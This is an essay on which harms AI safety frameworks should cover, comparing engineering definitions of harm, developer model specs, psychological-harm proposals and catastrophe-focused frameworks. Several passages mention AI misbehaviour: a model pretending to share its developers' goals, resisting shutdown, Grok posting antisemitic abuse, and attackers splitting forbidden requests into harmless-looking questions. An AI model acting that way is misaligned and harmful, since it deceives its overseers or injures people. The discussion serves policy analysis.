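# Which Harms an AI Safety Framework Should Cover: Offence, Physical Injury and Catastrophic Risk

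## What "safety" and "harm" mean in engineering and in AI

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. People who call their work "safety" do not agree on what counts as harm. Some study robots and medical software that could injure a person. Others study the chance that a very capable system could help to kill millions of people or escape human control. Still others try to keep chatbots from producing insults, pornography and dangerous advice.

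The disagreement matters in practice because companies, standards bodies and legislatures now write safety frameworks, which set out the harms a developer has to assess and what it must then do, such as run further tests or delay a release. If a framework leaves out a harm, a court or a customer may still care about it, but the framework doesn't require anyone to look for it. Which harms a framework should cover depends largely on what "safety" and "harm" mean, and engineers had defined both words long before chatbots existed.

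### The engineering vocabulary

The usual reference is Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a short document for people who draft technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The guide's definition of harm covers injuries to people, ill effects on their health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

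The spinning blade of a table saw is a hazard, even when the workshop is empty. The harm is a severed finger. According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on how often hands come near the blade, whether something goes wrong while they are there (such as the wood kicking back), and whether the operator can pull away in time. A guard over the blade makes a cut less likely, though a cut that does happen may be just as deep. If an unguarded saw cuts someone once in ten years and a guarded one once in two hundred, and the cuts are equally bad, the guard divides the risk by twenty.

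That sum multiplies likelihood by severity, the common technical shorthand for risk. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, uses it too, but warns that the result is less objective than it looks because much of what goes into it is hard to quantify. Severity does at least have conventional scales. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, describes one with four levels. The lowest covers injuries that need no more than first aid, and the highest covers long-term damage to health, or death. Assessors place an injury on the scale partly by whether the victim can recover from it.

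Engineers also rank the remedies, and ISO/IEC put safe design first, guards second and warnings last. A design change tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people take them off, and users do not always read the instructions. For the saw, the best remedy might be rollers that feed in the wood so that no hand comes near the blade. The manufacturer also has to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from how people behave. Examples are a carpenter who removes the guard to work faster and a child who wanders into the workshop, since the guide calls for particular attention to people whose age or mental condition puts them at greater risk.

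This does not make any saw free of risk. The remaining risk only has to be "tolerable" or "acceptable", which the ISO/IEC guide treats as synonyms and defines as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". An engineer's estimate of how often the guard will fail cannot settle how many lost fingers a society should accept. Habli makes the same point about AI and wants the people who would bear the risk to have a say in the decision. The guide advises against using "safe" as an adjective, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because buyers are likely to take the word as a promise of no risk.

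The 1999 edition of the guide referred to "physical injury", as does Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary. The 2014 edition dropped "physical". The medical device standard, ISO 14971, has the same definition without that word, as quoted by Johner Institute, a consultancy. The consultancy says harm from medical devices usually means damage to a part of the body, such as a cut, or the loss of a function, such as sight. Habli recalls that safety engineers traditionally considered bodily health, then property, and only more recently added psychological health and the environment. The current definition can therefore include psychological injury, but it does not list insult, unfair treatment or falsehood as such.

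### How a chatbot's answer comes to be "unsafe"

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. A chat model is a language model trained further for conversation. Without that further training, a language model will continue a racist rant as readily as a bread recipe, so the developer has to decide what it should and should not produce. That decision has three stages: rules, training and scoring.

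Developers used to keep their rules for model behaviour mostly to themselves. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish them, usually under the name "model spec". The best-known example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), begins with the company's aims: to give developers and users a useful product, to prevent serious harm to them and to others, and to protect the company itself from legal and reputational damage to its "license to operate".

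OpenAI then sorts the rules by who may switch them off. Four of the levels in the October 2025 edition look like this:

| Level | Who can switch the rule off | What the rules at this level restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, short of a new edition | Steps for making biological or nuclear weapons; encouragement of self-harm; hateful content about protected groups; the full lyrics of songs still in copyright |
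| System | OpenAI | Erotica and extreme gore, outside contexts such as science or art |
| User | The user or the developer of an app, by asking outright | Gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | The user or the developer of an app, even by implication | Swearing |

A balding professor may therefore ask for jokes about his hairline and get them, and anyone who asks the model to talk like a pirate has lifted the guideline on swearing. Nobody can lift the ban on "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" a protected group, which has the same rank as the ban on instructions for spreading a pathogen. A rule's rank determines who can override it and does not measure the severity of the harm. A company may want the final decision for many reasons, including copyright law, and OpenAI cannot think that reproducing a pop lyric is as dangerous as spreading anthrax.

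OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, one of which is "harm minimization". Much of the detailed guidance on style has gone, but rules of manners remain. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes "respecting firm safety boundaries", while another value, care, includes "following relevant social and professional norms". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the company's absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority much as before. He also noticed that OpenAI's explanation of the root level now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law, which he thinks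 is a change for the worse.

Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, has a comparable document for its model Claude, which also covers both weapons and the model's manner. According to Fortune (2026), the document prohibits Claude from ever giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack and describes Claude as potentially "like a brilliant friend" with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge.

Developers then train the model. In refusal training, the older method, it learns to turn down requests that the rules forbid. Anthropic has Claude criticise and rewrite its own answers against the written principles, as Fortune describes, so that human graders are not the only guide. In August 2025 OpenAI moved to a method called safe-completion. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains why with the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user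 may be planning a party or a bomb, and the wording gives no clue. The training therefore focuses on the model's answer, and aims for the most helpful one within the limits. OpenAI calls this "safety training". In workshop terms, refusal training and safe-completion both seem closer to a guard than to safe design, since the dangerous knowledge may still be in the model and a determined user can look for a way round.

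The developer then tests the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces a set of test scenarios that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and it charts how well successive models comply with each section. Outsiders run similar checks on the same mixture of rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which measures whether models keep to their developers' rules, notes that OpenAI's guidelines range from avoiding extremist content to expressing empathy or "rational optimism".

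People call an answer unsafe when it fails a test that the developer classes as a safety test. A more neutral term is rule-breaking output, meaning an output that conflicts with what the developer wants the model to say or do, whether or not anyone is harmed. A compliance score counts such outputs. Estimating risk in the engineer's sense also requires knowing how often these outputs lead to injury and how severe the injuries are, neither of which the score includes. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, goes further and argues that doing what the developer intends is a separate property from safety.

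OpenAI covers safety in several documents. It describes the Model Spec as an account of how models should behave in general. A separate Preparedness Framework covers the risks from the most advanced capabilities and the safeguards those risks require. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bind customers, who can lose access if they break them.

### Three uses of one word

The engineering use is the oldest, and it came to AI with the machines that AI now helps to run, such as cars and hospital equipment. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces research on catastrophe to the early days of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the "dominance of the machine". That line of thought led to work on alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people generally,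 intend. It also shaped SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that dealt chiefly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, and which the governor vetoed. The third use comes from content moderation. Social media companies had long called the departments that remove threats, pornography and racial abuse "trust and safety". When chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, their makers had to deal with much the same material, now written by their own products, and they used the word "safety" for this work too. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities work together without agreeing on what it means. As a result, two people can both certify a model as safe after checking different things. Wang points out that a model that satisfied SB 1047 might still have failed the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination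 as part of safety.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases put the three uses next to one another.

1. The joke. A user asks a chat assistant for a crude ethnic joke. The developer's rules forbid it, and the assistant tells one anyway.
2. The teenager. Over several weeks a companion chatbot, a product that people talk to as they would to a friend, encourages a distressed teenager's thoughts of self-harm.
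3. The robot. A language model runs a robot in a warehouse. The robot closes its gripper on a worker's hand and crushes it.
4. The hiring model. An employer lets a model sort job applications, and the model rejects qualified applicants from one group.
5. The epidemic. Attackers want to spread a disease but lack some of the knowledge. A model gives them the help they lacked, and an epidemic begins.

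The joke, the teenager's chatbot and the help with the epidemic all break prohibitions of the highest rank in OpenAI's October 2025 rules. The robot may have broken no content rule, because a command to close a gripper is inoffensive as text. Each of the hiring model's rejections can look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

The ISO/IEC definition of harm divides the cases differently. It covers a crushed hand, deaths in an epidemic and any injury the teenager suffers. It does not cover the offence that the joke may cause, which here means disgust, shock, shame or anger without lasting injury. The rejected applicants have lost work and income, but not their health, and probably not property in the ordinary sense. Their harm is systemic, meaning that it spreads across a group or an institution, as discrimination does.

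Habli treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a matter of security. The robot therefore belongs with industrial accidents and the epidemic with sabotage, although a model produced the output that caused the harm in both cases. The joke is harder to classify, because the user got exactly what he asked for.

Do these cases differ in kind, or only in how likely and severe the damage is? Which of them belong in one safety framework?

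## The engineering view: safety means freedom from injury, not obedience to the developer

Safety engineers would begin with the robot, because it has injured a worker and they need to prevent another injury. The robot may well have followed its instructions, but that is a separate question. Khlaaf builds her argument on this distinction in her 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. She thinks AI developers have confused deciding what a system should do with finding out whom it could hurt, two jobs that engineers keep separate.

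### Khlaaf's argument

She starts from the system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people who ordered or built it. The warehouse robot, for example, might be required to pick up any box within four seconds. The human values that alignment aims at are, in practice, what some group of people wants from the system. Alignment is therefore an unusually broad and subjective requirement, and a developer who achieves it has built what those people wanted.

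Safety engineers ask what injury or damage could follow both if the system fails and if it works exactly as specified. The robot meets its four-second requirement whenever it grips a box in time, even if a worker is still straightening the box. Checking the robot against that requirement would never reveal the danger, because the time pressure contributes to it. Khlaaf concludes that safety has to cover harm to others that arises "due to the intent itself".

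A developer that treats alignment as safety can declare a model safe once the model does what the developer wants. Khlaaf says this has allowed companies to "abdicate safety". For example, a high score for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec shows that a model follows OpenAI's wishes, but not that the model is safe. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment even if a developer sincerely forbids harmful and biased answers, because well-meant specifications have effects that nobody foresaw. For the same reason, she refuses to treat alignment as a branch of safety.

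A robot whose goals match human values can still crush someone's hand if its camera is dirty. A defender of alignment could reply that such a robot is not aligned, because people value their hands. But if "aligned" also means that the robot's behaviour never hurts anyone, somebody has to find out which behaviour hurts people and how often, which is the risk assessment Khlaaf was asking for.

Obedience and harm can therefore occur in any combination. In this table "harm" has the engineering sense, except where marked.

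| | Someone is harmed | Nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The output obeys the developer's rules | The robot closes its gripper on command and crushes a hand. Grok posts antisemitic abuse (harm only in a wider sense) | A chatbot gives a correct recipe for bread |
| The output breaks the developer's rules | A model supplies the knowledge that attackers lacked, and people die | A chatbot tells a crude ethnic joke to the man who asked for it |

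A compliance test distinguishes the table's rows, and a risk assessment distinguishes its columns. A developer that runs only the compliance test will flag the joke but miss the robot, because that test doesn't measure risk.

Real cases can be messy, as when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X in July 2025. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's explanation, in which xAI traced the posts to three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the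 chatbot.

Outsiders can check part of this account because xAI publishes instructions for Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that over the 4 July holiday weekend, before the antisemitic posts, the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A public and apparently deliberate instruction therefore encouraged the same kind of output as the lines that xAI says it restored by accident. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

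Grok followed the instructions it had, but The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes a statement from xAI that the update made Grok "deviate from its intended behavior". A test of whether Grok followed its instructions would not have caught the problem. Whether the posts caused harm is also open to dispute, since abuse of a group is harm in the ISO/IEC sense only if it damages somebody's health or leads to violence.

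Khlaaf gives a clearer example of her own, a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Because its training data contain too few pictures of darker skin, it may classify a dark-skinned patient's cancer as benign or miss it altogether. The patient would then go untreated, even though the program had broken no rule about what it may say.

### The harms she counts

Khlaaf's list of harms covers more than injury. She adapts it from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which contractors use to find and reduce hazards in weapons, vehicles and software. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. Slides from 2024 on the website of NDIA, the American defence industry association, describe a working group that could recommend revising the standard, replacing it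 with a non-government one or cancelling it.

The dollar limits below are those of the 2012 edition.

| Level | MIL-STD-882E | Khlaaf's version for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", irreversible significant environmental damage, or significant loss of systems or assets |
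| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to just under $10 million | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm; consequential errors affecting many people; reversible significant environmental damage; considerable loss of assets |
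| 3. Marginal (Khlaaf: major) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to just under $1 million | Injury to a few people or consequential errors affecting them, reversible environmental damage, or moderate loss of assets |
| 4. Negligible (Khlaaf: minor) | Injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 | Injury or errors with no long-term harm, minimal environmental damage, or negligible loss of assets |

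Assessors combine the severity level with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the skin cancer hazard 2B, which means critical and probable.

Her version ranks discrimination one level below death, but only where it "may result in mental or physical harm". She attaches no such condition to consequential errors affecting many people, so a thousand wrongly rejected job applications would presumably qualify. She also tells assessors to consider race, disability, religion and other protected characteristics throughout a system's life, and to examine "Opportunity and Livelihood" as an area of use. Her appendix therefore doesn't support the view that only bodily injury counts.

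Khlaaf insists on the procedure, under which a harm belongs in the assessment if somebody can name the hazard that leads to it and judge how bad and how frequent it would be. Frequency is difficult to judge. Engineers have failure rates for valves and switches, but the design of a learned model, as Khlaaf puts it, determines how it learns and not what it learns. She calls estimating failure probabilities an open problem and leaves it to others. The frequency rating B in 2B is therefore a judgement, and a company that wanted a C could probably find someone to argue for it.

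### From a hazard to a requirement

Khlaaf wants each assessment to cover a particular use, because the same system can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not do so on city streets in bad weather. Likewise, a general-purpose language model needs one assessment for use in a warehouse and another for use as a companion chatbot.

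The warehouse assessment might go as follows, with invented figures. The hazard is a gripper that closes with bone-breaking force while a hand is within its reach. Its severity is critical, since crushing a hand can cause permanent partial disability. The gripper closes 2,000 times in a shift, and once in every 100,000 closures a worker's hand is between its fingers, which happens about once every 50 shifts. If workers pull free nine times out of ten, the robot crushes a hand every 500 shifts, or about twice a year in a warehouse that runs three shifts a day. Hardly anyone would call that rate tolerable.

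The best remedy in the ISO/IEC order is a change of design, such as a gripper too weak to break bones. If the boxes are too heavy for that, the next best is a guard, such as a sensor that detects hands. The safety requirement is then that the gripper must not close while the sensor detects anything other than a box between its fingers, and that the sensor must detect a hand at least 99 times in 100. This lowers the expected rate to one crushed hand in 50,000 shifts, or roughly one in 46 years. The assessor then recalculates the risk and looks for hazards introduced by the sensor, such as a heavy box slipping because the gripper opened too soon.

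This requirement doesn't cover what the language model writes, and the sensor should work even when the model issues a bad command. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for drones, in which a separate monitor can stop an AI component from sending the propellers commands for sudden, large changes of direction. The warehouse could put a small conventional program between the model and the gripper.

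They also work through the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce this risk, the alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. The other hazard is a false alarm, which sends crews to a place with no fire while a real one spreads elsewhere. The service must therefore raise no more false alarms than the existing one, which averages 52 a month. Any customer would want accurate alerts, but engineers need a hazard analysis to determine how accurate they must be.

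### When a content rule is a safety requirement

A rule about what a model may say can also come from a hazard. Suppose a developer studies how attackers might spread a disease, finds that many of them get stuck at the same laboratory step, and forbids its model to explain that step. Like the ban on ethnic jokes, this rule tells a model what not to say, but the developer derived it from a hazard, as the warehouse did with the sensor. Some content rules are therefore safety requirements, and they differ from the rest in their origin, whatever output they forbid.

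Khlaaf's method can accommodate this objection. She defines safety requirements as the actions that assessors specify to reduce the risk from a hazard, and a ban on explaining a laboratory step is one such action. The objection does refute the cruder position that controlling a model's text can never be safety work. It would also require developers to show, for every rule in a safety framework, who could be injured without it, how, and how much the rule reduces the chance of injury.

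OpenAI's ban on instructions for spreading a pathogen should pass that test easily. Its guideline on swearing and its ban on reproducing song lyrics would fail, whatever their other merits. The ban on demeaning jokes might pass or fail depending on how the model is used. Because Khlaaf lists incitement and radicalisation among the critical hazards, an assessor could check whether a bot that posts racist jokes to a large audience might lead to an assault. Such a link is much harder to find for a single joke told in private to someone who wanted to hear it. The same joke could therefore violate a safety requirement on X but only a house rule in a private chat, which fits Khlaaf's insistence on assessing each use separately.

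Even a well-founded rule can leave the hazard in place. Attackers might obtain the forbidden step by asking about its parts in separate, harmless-looking questions, and the model would still pass its compliance test. A company that dislikes swearing can also easily ban it first and write a hazard analysis afterwards to justify the ban. Checking that a rule came from a hazard analysis therefore works only if someone outside the company reads the analysis and asks for the evidence.

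### Adding psychological harm

Khlaaf mentions mental harm in her table without much discussion. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), a University of York group that includes engineers, philosophers and a lawyer, make a full argument for including it. They point out that safety engineers already study overloaded pilots, but mostly because an overloaded pilot may crash. They want mental harm to count even when nothing crashes.

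They take their precedent from social media, where Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and they think safety engineers should likewise count psychological harm from AI. Besides reports of chatbots that hurt vulnerable users, they give the less obvious example of Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora handles all the easy cases, the clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Dora would have done its job perfectly, so this is another case in which a system causes harm while obeying its developer.

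They define psychological harm as "emotional or mental suffering or distress". This definition covers passing frustration, sadness and anger, so even the offence caused by a crude joke is a harm. They reject a stricter threshold, such as a diagnosis of mental illness, because it would not reflect what users experience. Assessors decide later which risks are acceptable, so a chatbot that occasionally annoys people can still be considered safe.

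Much then depends on who decides which risks are acceptable. ISO/IEC appeal to the current values of society. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further precautions. If an AI company is its own acceptance authority, Khlaaf's complaint applies again when risks are judged, because the company may call its users' distress acceptable even though it no longer calls its own wishes safety.

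Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. The diagram has an unwanted event in the centre, causes on the left and consequences on the right, with the measures that interrupt each path in between. In their example, the event is toxic output from a conversational agent, and one cause is that the developers monitor the system too little. The preventive control between this cause and the event is more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke toxic answers before users do. The consequences are minor and major psychological harms. A reactive control between the event and these harms limits the damage after a toxic answer has appeared. Their example is a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot, which they think could matter especially for children. A more elaborate diagram would also show the conditions that make a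 control fail.

Grok's posts fit the same pattern. The return of old instructions was a cause, and a stricter check on updates might have been a preventive control. The antisemitic posts were the event. Disabling the chatbot was a reactive control, but it came slowly, after the instructions had been live for 16 hours. The consequences presumably ranged from disgust to fear among the people Grok abused.

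The diagram sensibly shows the toxic answer as an event that may or may not lead to harm. Both the joke and the companion chatbot's encouragement of self-harm could go at the knot, with different consequences on the right. But the diagram contains no numbers, so an assessor cannot tell from it how often a toxic answer makes a depressed person worse, or how many such cases a cap on use would prevent. Without some estimate of both, the assessor can hardly judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

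### Leaving out systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms such as discrimination and damage to democracy, mainly because safety engineers have no workable way to identify and assess them. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the software. Testers often cannot detect them in a model's outputs.

Fearnley and colleagues also fear that the field would take on too much. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency preventing discrimination and retraining workers who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and colleagues assign such matters to ethics, and treat safety as necessary but not sufficient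 for a system to be ethical.

The practical reason is weak for the hiring model. An auditor with a few thousand applications can compare how often the model rejects equally qualified people from different groups, which is probably easier than predicting whether a chatbot will deepen someone's depression. The reason is stronger for slow, diffuse harms such as loss of trust in elections, but even there, the lack of a method may be a reason to develop one. Fearnley and colleagues themselves recall that engineers successfully worked with outside specialists when they began to assess environmental damage, and they recommend doing the same for psychological harm. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object more generally to defining AI safety by the methods of safety engineering.

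A framework that excluded harms for lack of reliable estimates would have to exclude many of them, including physical injuries caused by failures of learned models. According to Khlaaf, nobody can yet calculate how often these models will fail.

The boundary between safety and ethics is also hard to maintain. Fearnley and colleagues mention people whom badly designed systems falsely accused of debt or deprived of care, and reasonably suppose that many of them suffered psychologically. By the same reasoning, a rejected applicant's despair is a safety matter, but an engineer who wanted to reduce it would have to start with the discrimination that caused it, which is classed as an ethics matter.

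Their worry about overload is more persuasive, because a team that knows grippers and sensors might handle employment law badly. That supports giving the hiring model to people with different training, who could still work under the same safety framework.

### The dispute over safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power, the results of a risk assessment go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Habli and colleagues date the practice to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Alignment researchers have since borrowed the idea for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

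Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety cases for AI leave out much of what makes a safety case work. Most concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they base the argument that an aircraft is safe on decisions made throughout its design, not merely on test flights without a crash. A comparable argument for a language model would cover the period from the choice of training data until the developer withdrew the model.

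They also object to the choice of hazards. One of the founding papers on these safety cases, published by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in 2024, covers only catastrophes, which it describes as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, the mistake of giving a system the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when it could do harm on that scale. An engineer ordinarily records the hazard first and judges its severity afterwards. They add that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could do psychological harm far below such a threshold.

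This criticism matters because people who borrow safety cases for AI justify them by their record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that the borrowers can no longer appeal to that record if they drop the methods. But the record is less solid than this suggests. Habli and colleagues report that critics find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and concede that industries adopted them largely because the idea looked sensible. They also note that a review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how safety cases can decline into paperwork. Departing from established practice may be a mistake, but the age of the practice is not enough to prove it.

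Feakins and colleagues do not have a finished alternative either. They admit that frontier AI lacks the settled standards from which other industries derive safety requirements, and count this among the most significant challenges. Their worked example starts from the goal that a frontier system should have no catastrophic impact and examines two hazards: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They therefore disagree with alignment researchers more about method than about whether catastrophe deserves attention. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote all the York papers discussed here, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement between separate groups would.

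### Verdicts on the five cases

These verdicts apply each version's definitions to the invented cases.

| Case | Khlaaf's version | Fearnley and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| The joke | A broken rule, and outside safety unless an assessor can trace a route to injury | At most a minor psychological harm, and probably an acceptable risk |
| The teenager | Inside: manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm is critical, and a death is catastrophic | Inside, even if the teenager never suffers a physical injury |
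| The robot | Inside, whether or not the robot obeyed | Inside, for the same reason |
| The hiring model | Inside, as discrimination that may damage health or as consequential errors affecting many people | The discrimination belongs to ethics, though severe distress among applicants could count |
| The epidemic | Inside | Inside |

Khlaaf's assessor would exclude the joke because it causes no injury. Fearnley and colleagues would include it and then probably accept the risk, so the practical result is similar. Their approach has the advantage that somebody examines the joke before dismissing it, and might notice if the same assistant were telling such jokes to schoolchildren every day.

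The epidemic stays on both lists even though the attackers intend the harm. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from the outside world, from safety, which protects the outside world from the system. But she treats a threat from an attacker as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include it. Her severity scale suits this case less well because its top level begins at a single death, which puts an epidemic that kills a million people in the same category as one fatal accident in the warehouse.

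## The catastrophe view: keep the framework for mass harm

Some researchers object to any scale that gives an epidemic the same rank as a single fatal accident. They want a safety framework to cover only events that could kill very many people or leave humanity unable to control its machines. Crushed hands, biased hiring and crude jokes would still need rules, but other people would write them and would not call them safety rules.

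### Different problems, different names

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, includes two well-known statements of this position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could exterminate humanity, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks to use AI for fair loans, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent collapse), was milder. He said that people who worry about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and guessed that the field had reached "maximum safety coverage before we start using other adjectives".

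Neither man said that unfair loans don't matter. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model turns down black applicants will study lending records and credit law, whereas a researcher has to run experiments on a model to find out whether it would resist being switched off. A team can be excellent at one of these jobs and useless at the other. Albergotti also reported a worry that using one word for both bioweapons and the ethnic mix of generated pictures would draw the bioweapons work into a political quarrel about "woke AI".

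This supports having separate frameworks, but it doesn't settle the boundaries between them. Yudkowsky sorts harms by the kind of problem, not by the number of deaths. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen is misusing a tool, and in that respect he is more like a dishonest banker than an AI that acts against its developers. The companies' frameworks still cover him because of how many people he could kill.

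The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument from irreversibility in *Existential Risks* (2002). Engineers can learn from accidents, as when a saw maker redesigns a guard after users lose fingers, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Bostrom therefore ruled out trial and error for existential risks and called for foresight instead. The argument is strongest for extinction and weakens as the death toll falls. Humanity recovered from the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, and public health services learned from it.

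Another argument for focusing on mass harm is its scale. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, the same as for a defect that is certain to kill 1,000. The defect would appear repeatedly in the developer's incident reports, but the epidemic would not appear in them until it began. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore never prepare for the epidemic, which is a good reason to look for such risks deliberately. It is a weaker reason to ignore the defect, which is just as bad by the same calculation.

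Another argument for keeping the framework for mass harm is that other safeguards against it may be inadequate. Bostrom thought that existing institutions had grown out of experience with other kinds of risk and might fail against this one. He also expected markets to supply too little protection, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. A worker with a crushed hand can turn to a workplace inspectorate, and an applicant rejected by software can rely on equality laws that predate it. But when AI companies began writing these frameworks in 2023, no American authority had the legal power to block the release of a language model because it could teach someone to poison people.

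The argument is somewhat weaker now that legislatures have acted, and it never applied equally well to every lesser harm. An equality regulator can sue an employer but rarely sees how the employer's model works. The argument is weakest for the distressed teenager, because companion chatbots were on sale for years before legislators gave their makers any specific duties towards young users.

### How the view became company policy and law

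OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is separate from its Model Spec, is the fullest corporate version of this view. It covers "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with lesser harms by other means.

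The procedure begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model's ability could lead to harm on that scale. OpenAI then sets two thresholds for the ability. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and do all the engineering without people. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice.

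Other developers have followed the same general plan. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to an independent summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company builds the framework around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

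Legislators then turned parts of these voluntary schemes into legal duties. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to the Californian text, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy these laws. In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

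| Document | How bad the harm must be | Which risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
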